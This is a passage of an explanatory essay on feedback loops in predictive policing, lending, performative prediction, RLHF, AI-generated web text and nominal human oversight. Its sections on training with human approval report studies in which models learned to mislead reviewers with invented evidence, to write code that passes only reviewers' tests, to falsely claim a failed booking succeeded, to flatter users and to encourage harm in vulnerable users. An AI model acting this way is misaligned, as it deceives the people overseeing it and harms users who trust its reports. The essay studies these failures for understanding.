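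With larger differences, the runaway can happen quickly. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use prepared by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula gives the busier area about 60% of the patrols. That is fairly close to the correct share, but the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which they don't.

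Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discovered crimes. When an officer finds a crime in one district, the force adds it to the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. At a 60:40 split, A gets 60% of the visits but keeps 40% of its finds, while B gets 40% and keeps 60%. Both products are 24%, so districts with equal crime now add records at the same rate, and the split moves towards 50:50. A force could also keep every record but give less weight to those from districts that officers visit more often, as survey statisticians do for people who are more likely to be sampled.

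The correction worked in simulations of the urn and of PredPol, a commercial policing program, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. It can't help if police never patrol A, because there would be no finds from A to keep or reweight. The simulations also simplify how police behave, so they show that the loop can occur, but not how much of any real city's patrol pattern is due to it.

### Loans that nobody made

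A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label, or recorded outcome. It also affects employers, who see only how the people they hired perform, and courts, which can't find out whether a prisoner they didn't release would have reoffended.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 10%. It once lent to 20 freelancers during a recession and six defaulted, so its model estimates their risk at 30%, although the true figure in normal times is 8%. Because of that estimate, the bank turns freelancers away, collects no new evidence about them, and still predicts 30% ten years later.

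If the bank had made the opposite mistake and predicted 8% for a group whose true risk was 30%, it would have lent to them, lost money and corrected the model. Selective labels therefore tend to preserve overestimates of risk while exposing underestimates. The usual test on held-back data wouldn't reveal the overestimates, because the bank chose to make those loans too.

Human exceptions can mislead the bank too. Suppose its loan officers approved 50 freelancers against the model's advice and only two defaulted. That 4% default rate may understate the risk for freelancers in general, because the officers could have picked the ones who brought in signed contracts for the coming year. If the model has no data on contracts, the bank can't tell how well the other freelancers would have repaid their loans.

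### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank's prediction can also affect whether the borrower repays. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to a customer it considers risky, which makes her more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Here the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it, and ℓ for the error on one case Z, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

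PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the smallest error of any model on the data its use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers default at a bank's standard interest rate, and for each percentage point of default it predicts, the bank raises their interest rate enough to cause another 0.4 points of default. The bank predicts 6%, raises the interest rate, and sees 8.4% default. It retrains and predicts 8.4%, which leads to 9.4%, and so on until the prediction is stable at 10%, where it matches the actual default rate.

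The 10% prediction is also perfectly accurate on average, although the bank's interest rates cause four of the ten defaults in every hundred loans. If the bank always predicted zero and charged everyone the standard rate, only 6% would default. Its average squared error would also fall, from 0.09 to 0.06, because rarer outcomes are easier to predict. Under this measure, the zero prediction is the performative optimum, even though retraining would immediately move the bank away from it.

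Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is well behaved and the data don't react too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all, and that retraining sometimes leads straight to it. Developers may still settle for stability because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, a stable model is easier to reach and certify, and ordinary retraining is enough to find it.

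A low performative risk doesn't mean that a model is good for people either, so someone still has to decide which outcomes are worth having. The zero prediction helps borrowers because default is rare. If most of a group were going to default anyway, a model could reduce its error by pushing the rest into default.

### Rewarding what reviewers accept

When developers train a language model on human approval, the raters' mistakes become part of what it learns. Suppose a model gives a fluent wrong answer to a hard question 30% of the time and a plainly worded right answer the other 70%. Suppose also that hurried raters prefer the fluent wrong answer in 60% of comparisons between the two.

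Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next in an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first turns the comparisons into a numerical reward, and a 60:40 preference gives the wrong answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In this example:

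new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × (0.6/0.4)^β

| Training pressure β | Share of wrong answers |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A modest bias among raters can therefore become a very strong one in the model. If raters had preferred the right answer by 60:40, a β of 5 would have cut the share of wrong answers to about 5%. Whether the same training helps or harms depends on whether raters prefer the right answer more than half the time.

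*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and the researchers compared their verdicts with correct answers established separately.

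One version of the reading model was rewarded by a program that imitated raters on this task, and the other by a program trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests. These tests stood in for human approval because a pilot study had found that people judged programs mostly by running a few simple tests of their own.

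| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, imitated raters | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The catch rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the earlier and later mistakes were on the same questions. Reviewers hadn't become lazy either, as those checking programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests.

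After training, the reading model made more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests reviewers were likely to try. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

The models were small and are now old, and the reviewers had little time, so the numbers don't apply to current systems. But the training reward does seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

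### Training on what users like

Thumbs-up ratings from users are cheaper than ratings from paid raters, but users often can't see what a system did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted help with a booking. The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, and it learned to encourage that behaviour in those users while treating the others properly.

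A less extreme case occurred in a real product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and affirmed whatever they believed. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including to the model's memory of users, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

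Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started. The trial was a poor check on this fault because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users were pleased.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, even when the models had instructions to be truthful.

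The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models, the programs that score answers during training, on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. On most questions, corrections scored higher, and stronger optimisation for the reward made the tested model less sycophantic.

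Human raters may also deserve less blame than they usually get. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human preferences. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Many of the larger gaps were on claims where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. But on false claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena users and −2.3 in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The gap seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to do.

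Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Training on preferences raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had learned from example answers. This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy, but none of the three models trained on live thumbs-up data, so it doesn't settle what happened with GPT-4o. Developers also sometimes use existing models to write the example answers, which might pass on habits those models learned from approval.

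### A hypothesis about tired reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell et al., August 2026) suggests that approval fatigue could affect an agent's training. A tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent on it. The agent then produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

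This is a hypothesis. Their paper contains no experiment, and nobody seems to have shown that a deployed agent became easier to approve because its reviewers were tired. The separate steps are plausible, since reviewers refuse fewer dangerous requests late in a session and Wen's models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. But the loop requires the developer to train on those approvals, so it wouldn't include an agent that learns only from whether its code passes thorough tests.

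Developers could test the hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers show signs of fatigue, and checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality. If approvals rose after each round of training while a rested expert found as many mistakes as before, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis.

### What a human check can find

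An inspector could verify every crime record from district A, find them all accurate, and learn nothing about unrecorded crime in district B. Similarly, an auditor who reads every loan file at a bank can't learn from them whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Reviewing the cases a system selected can't reveal what it left out, so the reviewer needs evidence from outside that selection.

The police force could choose the location of one shift in ten by lottery and estimate crime rates from those shifts alone. On those shifts, officers would search for crime in places where they have no particular reason to suspect anyone, and would stop some residents they would otherwise have left alone. Areas that actually have more crime would also lose some protection.

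Surveys can provide evidence without requiring police to send officers anywhere. The Oakland estimates of drug use drew on public health data, which don't depend on where police patrol. But people answer health surveys believing that their answers won't be used against them or their neighbours. If the police start using the results to plan drug patrols, people may reasonably feel betrayed, and they will answer later surveys less honestly.

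The bank could check whether rejected freelancers repaid loans from other lenders. That means following the finances of people who got nothing from the bank, and it leaves out anyone whom every lender refused. To learn about them, the bank has to explore by deliberately lending to some people its model would reject. A hundred randomly chosen freelancers would almost certainly be enough to tell an 8% risk from a 30% one. But if the model is right, about 30 of them will have debts they can't repay, and the bank will have expected this when it lent to them. It could forgive those debts, but it can't announce that in advance without giving people a reason to default.

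Random lending isn't enough when the prediction itself causes defaults. If the bank charges everyone the interest rate its stable model recommends, a random sample will confirm that 10% default. To learn that the higher rate causes some of those defaults, the bank has to charge some borrowers the standard rate and see that only 6% of them default. Until the trial ends, the other borrowers pay more only because of random assignment.

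For models trained on approval, experts with enough time can check a random sample of answers against outside evidence. They would have to read private conversations, some about illness or grief. A random sample could also miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none from vulnerable users. The developer could sample those users more heavily, but it would first have to identify them, and it could misuse that information.

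Some exploration is unacceptable at any scale. A court can't release people at random after a model predicts they will kill someone, just to find out whether the model is too pessimistic. But it can sometimes learn from existing differences between judges. If cases are assigned to judges at random and one judge releases more people than another, researchers can see how the additional people behaved. This evidence exists only because some people stayed in jail when a different judge would have released them.

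## How unchecked AI could distort shared understanding

A crime-prediction program can distort one police force's records. A similar loop could affect what the public believes, because people read text that AI systems write, repeat some of it, and so produce the text from which later systems learn. The argument that this will distort shared understanding has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI text makes up a growing share of what people read and what models learn from.
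2. That text is narrower or less accurate than the sources behind it.
3. Readers and models treat it as independent evidence.
4. Errors spread faster than anyone corrects them.
5. So widely shared beliefs will drift away from the truth or become narrower.

The first premise is well supported, at least for the text that models learn from. The other three are true in some settings and false in others, depending largely on the kind of distortion.

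### False beliefs, fewer ideas and lost trust

Suppose tenants in a town ask a chatbot what to do about an eviction notice. If it tells them that a landlord must give one month's notice when the law requires two, they have a false belief. If it gives the correct notice period but doesn't mention the town's free mediation, they have fewer ideas about what to do. And if they have seen so many invented rules that they no longer believe the real one on the court's website, they have lost trust in a record.

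These outcomes don't always occur together. If a chatbot changed the minds of everyone in a town who believed the earth was flat, beliefs there would become less varied but more accurate. A study that finds less variety therefore hasn't shown that beliefs have become less accurate. Similarly, a campaign warning that much of the web is fake could protect readers from false claims but also make them doubt true ones.

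### How much of the web machines write

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training data. The study ran detection software on the pages and corrected the results for how often the software misses AI text or flags human text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but covered only English pages and made no such correction. A team from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford examined newly published websites, as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The marketing firm Graphite counted new articles, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

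| Source | What the researchers counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---:|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages online in August 2026, all languages | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| The Decoder | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Axios | New English articles since early 2025 | About half |

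The figures for new material are higher because many pages online are older than ChatGPT. They are also less certain. The Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, says that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that those pages are not a random sample.

It is harder to explain why two groups that used the same detector got 24% and 10%. Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages, so language doesn't explain the gap. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human pages, it would have to miss about six in ten AI pages to measure 10% when the true share is 24%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text, which may explain some of the gap.

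Both groups found a clear rise. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that the AI-generated share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, but the total can keep rising as new pages are added to old ones. All of these figures are far below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the European police agency, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026 (cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

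AI text is more common on less-connected websites, which may have hardly any readers. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are, and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group and 27.5% in the least-connected. Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the two least-connected groups, which include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will therefore see a smaller share of AI text than 24%, while a developer who downloads the whole archive gets all of it. However, about a quarter of American adults now use a chatbot every day, and nearly everything they read there is AI text.

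AI can also influence a page without writing any of it. *RAG Collapse*, a 2026 paper about models that look up documents before they answer, gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, although the model chose the films.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, think the usual remedies for model collapse don't help if human writers get their opinions from chatbots. These remedies include keeping old data, filtering out machine text and paying people to write something new. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how often people let a chatbot make important decisions for them, since most studies rely on reported use or willingness instead of observed decisions.

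### More variety, but less than a web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of the second premise. The study compared 27 language models with a web search on 155 topics, using 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay about democracy. A program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

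They then calculated the effective number of different claims, a measure that ecologists use for species. If p_i is the share of all claims that belong to group i, the score is:

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

A model that makes ten claims equally often scores 10. A model that makes one claim half the time and each of 50 others 1% of the time scores only about 14, even though it makes 51 different claims.

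Scores rose over roughly three years of releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. This is good evidence that answers are not steadily becoming more uniform. But GPT-5, the highest-scoring of the 27 models, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true gap is at least this large because of how the researchers adjusted for sample size.

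Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and models that could draw on search results made more varied claims than those that relied on memory. The variety gained from search depends on what the search returns, so much of it could disappear if AI text fills the results.

The models' answers were also skewed towards knowledge recorded in English. Wright and colleagues matched the claims in them to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any of them. Someone who asks in English about an event in one of these countries will tend to get the version written by English speakers.

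These scores don't measure accuracy, so a model that invented a new falsehood in every answer would score very well. The comparison also sets thousands of claims from repeated prompts against 40 web pages per topic, and few people read that many pages. A chatbot might widen the range of ideas for someone who would otherwise read only the first search result.

Some loss of variety can be deliberate. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) points out that training a model to be more accurate and less abusive reduces the range of things it is likely to write. The paper therefore tracks which ideas gain or lose prominence in models' answers about solutions to climate change, and reports that a model built for climate questions can preserve a broader range of ideas. Tracking individual ideas is more useful than a single diversity score, which can fall by the same amount whether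 a model drops a false claim or a workable solution.

### When a chatbot corrects people

AI text can be more accurate than what its readers already believed. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had over 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Each person explained the theory and their evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% true and none false.

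The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when somebody wants it to correct people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The second premise therefore depends heavily on what the operator wants the system to do.

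### Picking up a bias from a machine

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a program could make people more biased:

1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
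2. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.
3. Another 50 people judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer after each one, and could then change their own. Their first answers started at about 50% "more sad" and reached 61% by the end.

People gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer to the same set, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. When people saw other people's answers instead, their judgements did not become more biased.

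The program amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. If it can't tell why people chose "more sad" for a particular set, it can still improve its score by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", after which it answered "more sad" every time. With accurate labels and the same small bias, it didn't amplify the bias at all, so cleaner data would have prevented the problem.

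People also gave answers more weight because they believed a machine had produced them. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the program but in only 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented human answers as the program's, the rate rose from 11% to 32%, and when they presented the program's answers as human, it fell from 33% to 17%.

In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. A program that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their own estimates by only about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up. An accurate program helped, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

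The experiment did not complete the loop, because nobody retrained the program on the third group's answers. The participants also had only half a second and no other evidence. A tenant who asks about her own rent can check her lease, which should make her harder to mislead.

Users' confidence in a system is a poor sign that it is accurate. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in which flattering answers increased users' trust in the system and their dependence on it. Models can also give too much weight to familiar evidence. In simulations from *RAG Collapse*, the range of a model's answers collapsed when the documents it retrieved were ones it had written.

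### The same evidence counted twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out mathematically how a population could become stuck on a false belief. Suppose 100 people and one AI model are estimating the average rent in a city:

1. Each month, every person sees one new rent, and so does the model. They all keep a private estimate, which becomes more precise as they see more rents.
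2. The model collects the users' overall estimates and adds them to its own evidence. It multiplies the strength of each user's evidence by λ₁, so at λ₁ = 0.1 that evidence counts for a tenth of what the user claims.
3. The model reports its combined estimate to everyone. Users add it to their private evidence with a weight of λ₂.
4. The next month, users report their new overall estimates to the model, including the part that came from the model.

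The mistake in the last step is double counting. If a user saw a $1,300 flat in January, the model's figure soon includes it, and she counts it again as if somebody else had seen it. The model then collects that report again from her, and also from the 99 others who have now heard about the flat.

If N is the total number of participants including the model, each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by:

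(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the result is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone's estimate approaches the true rent. At exactly 1, the estimates still approach it, but people become overconfident. Above 1, the echoes grow, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate has no chance of converging on the truth. With 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction puts the result exactly at the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

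Suppose the product is 1.1 and everyone spends the first ten round trips reading a website that overstates rents by $100. After that, they see only accurate rents. Without the loop, accurate evidence would gradually erase the early error. With the loop, the first ten round trips keep about 61% of the total weight however long people continue, so their estimate stays about $61 too high while they become increasingly certain of it.

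The theorem shows that the group settles on a wrong value, but not how large the error is. If the early rents are a random sample and individual rents typically vary by $300, the same product of 1.1 leaves an error of only about $6. Lock-in is far more worrying when many people start with the same mistake than when their mistakes differ.

The threshold also seems easy to pass mainly because the model gives each user's evidence a fixed weight and adds it all up. If it averaged the evidence instead, with a weight of 1/100 for each of 100 users, the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Nobody has measured either kind of trust for a real chatbot, so we don't know whether the world is above or below the threshold.

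The assumption that nobody notices the double counting is also doubtful. A user who knew that the model had learned from people like her could give its agreement less weight. Qiu and colleagues mention two forces that could pull beliefs away from lock-in, fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of human opinion, but their equations include neither.

### What simulated users and real chat logs did

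Qiu and colleagues simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy play an expert authority that read everyone's opinions and issued a combined view. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged towards one end of the range of opinions. On one topic, opinions that had started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds.

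This is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the simulated users how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. The simulated users also all ran on the same model, so they may have shared a leaning that real people don't.

The chat logs are more informative. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models hosted on a third-party website. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion.

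On those subjects, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all subjects, variety fell for both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes use a versatile model to explore more ideas.

They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If each version had learned from people influenced by the previous one, variety should start falling faster after a switch. On the main measure, it did so all three times. But when the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, only two of their six tests found a significant decline, and the test on the main measure was not one of them.

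Messages about religion don't necessarily show what users believe, and users may ask a narrower range of questions because they have learned what the chatbot is good for. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides what it learned from users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised trials. A company that runs a chatbot could run one quite easily by keeping some users on an older version for longer.

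### Cheap answers and common knowledge

Beliefs could also narrow without anyone counting evidence twice, because looking things up properly costs more. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community in which each person can either learn from the full range of what is true or pay less for an AI answer from the middle of that range. Peterson explains in *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* that the public's knowledge in the model is an estimate based on the 100 most recent things people learned. With the default settings, a 20% discount on AI answers leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does.

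People in this model can seek out unusual knowledge if they think it will be worth it. They are less likely to do so once they have stopped seeing any, because they no longer know what they are missing. But the size of the effect depends on how much AI leaves out, and the rising diversity that Wright and colleagues measured suggests newer models may leave out less. The 2.3 figure also depends on the model's settings and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

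*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents an economic model of how AI affects the effort people put into solving problems. When a programmer works out why her code fails and posts the answer online, she solves her own problem and adds to what others can look up. If an AI agent solves it for her privately, she saves time but the public gains nothing. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI can replace so much human effort that general knowledge falls below a tipping point and keeps shrinking.

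*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how much people cut their effort, which the model doesn't measure, and on the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption looks increasingly hard to defend. There is some evidence about effort. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access was limited. Some of the lost questions were probably repetitive, and experienced programmers may have found other places to share what they knew.

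In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that easy copying may not make a population better off. Copying spreads because it saves effort, but as fewer people check the world for themselves, more of what the others copy is out of date. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and colleagues found the same paradox in simulations with an AI system to copy from. The paradox disappeared when people whose copied answer failed then learned for themselves. This result is more encouraging for people who get quick feedback, such as a programmer whose code crashes, than for a voter with a false belief about history, who may never find out it is false.

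### From a scanning error to 22 papers

There is no such thing as "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase has appeared in scientific papers. In an article for The Conversation in 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues traced its history:

1. In the 1950s a bacteriology journal published two papers in columns. When somebody later scanned the pages, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.
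2. In 2017 and 2019 the phrase turned up in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a translation error. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is real.
3. The phrase entered the training data of language models. When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models the beginning of a relevant passage, the older GPT-2 did not complete it with the phrase, but GPT-3 often did. So did GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
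4. By 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers on Google Scholar. One publisher had retracted a paper over it, and another had issued a correction after first defending the term.

The final step is less certain than the others. Nobody has shown how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a language model, and some authors may have mistranslated it or copied it from each other. The first two steps involved no language model, so the case also shows that scientists can repeat an error without AI.

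This error was unusually easy to trace because the phrase is nonsense and anyone can search for it. If a scanning mistake had changed a dose from 15 milligrams to 75, it would be hidden among thousands of correct uses of "75 milligrams."

An error spreads when people copy it faster than they remove it. Suppose every 100 copies lead to ten new ones each month and editors correct five. The number of copies then grows by 5% a month and more than triples in two years. If editors corrected twelve instead, the error would slowly disappear. AI makes copying easier, but it can also search a million documents for an error, so it could either increase or reduce the number of copies overall.

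Correcting published errors was slow even before chatbots. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined over 13,000 citations of biomedical papers made after those papers were retracted, and only 5.4% mentioned the retraction. A correction existed in nearly every case, but it appeared separately from the error.

Invented references are a newer problem. Language models can cite papers that don't exist, giving real authors and plausible titles. GPTZero, which sells software for finding such references, checked the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading event in AI research. It reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers. That is only about 1% of the papers, but several reviewers had read each one. An invented reference also becomes more convincing after a real paper cites it, because a later author who searches for the title will find it there.

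### What Wikipedia and publishers check

Many people read Wikipedia, developers use it as training data, and chatbots often draw on it for answers. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set two AI-text detectors to wrongly flag only about 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. At that setting, they flagged over 5% of new English articles. The flagged articles tended to be worse than average, and many promoted their author's business or took one side in a controversy.

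In August 2025, English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a rule that lets administrators delete AI-written pages without the usual week of discussion if no person appears to have reviewed them. The evidence has to be fairly obvious, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or a reference to a book that doesn't exist. This test is sensible because it looks for signs that nobody checked the text instead of relying on detection software. It won't catch a fluent article with real references that don't support its claims.

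Wikipedia's checks also depend on volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and partly blamed AI answers that people read without visiting Wikipedia. If fewer visitors become editors, Wikipedia will have fewer people to check a growing amount of text.

Most scientific publishers allow authors to use AI if they disclose it, but many authors don't disclose it. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on submissions to its ten journals and found likely AI text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed it, although disclosure was mandatory. The detector also flagged 5% of that year's peer reviews, even though the association had already banned reviewers from using language models. An author and a reviewer who rely on the same model may miss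 the same mistakes.

Much of this text may be accurate. Many scientists write in a second language and use a model to improve their English. A detector estimates whether AI wrote a sentence, which is weak evidence of whether the sentence is true. A publisher that rejected everything the detector flagged would therefore lose good research and still accept human errors.

Checking references is a better use of software. A program can look up each cited paper in a database independent of the model that wrote the text, and a person can investigate the ones it can't find. Somebody still has to read the papers that exist to see whether they support the claim. This takes much longer, and reviewers rarely do it for every reference.

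### When people doubt genuine records

Records can lose their value even if few of them are false, because people can dismiss real ones as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with over 15,000 American adults, who learned about real political scandals. When a politician falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation, support for the politician rose. The same excuse did not work against video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available, so the excuse may work better against video now.

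A reader who knows that one in five documents of some kind is fake should trust each of them less, and it would be a mistake to persuade her otherwise. She needs a way to tell which ones are genuine, such as asking the organisation named as the issuer.

That remedy burdens honest people. If forged payslips became common, the housing-benefit agency could ask employers to confirm every payslip. This would catch more forgeries, but claimants would wait longer for their rent money, and someone whose employer had gone out of business might have no way to prove that her payslip was real.

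## When oversight exists only on paper

An organisation that wants people to trust its decisions often promises that a person reviews them. This oversight is nominal if the reviewer cannot change outcomes, or in practice does not.

An outsider can hardly tell nominal oversight from effective oversight, because the job title and the signature on the file are the same. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that an organisation can keep nominal oversight while losing the capacity to scrutinise its systems, because its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens. If it does happen, the organisation wastes the reviewers' wages, and other people may stop testing the system because they think somebody is already checking it.

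### What 41 policies take for granted

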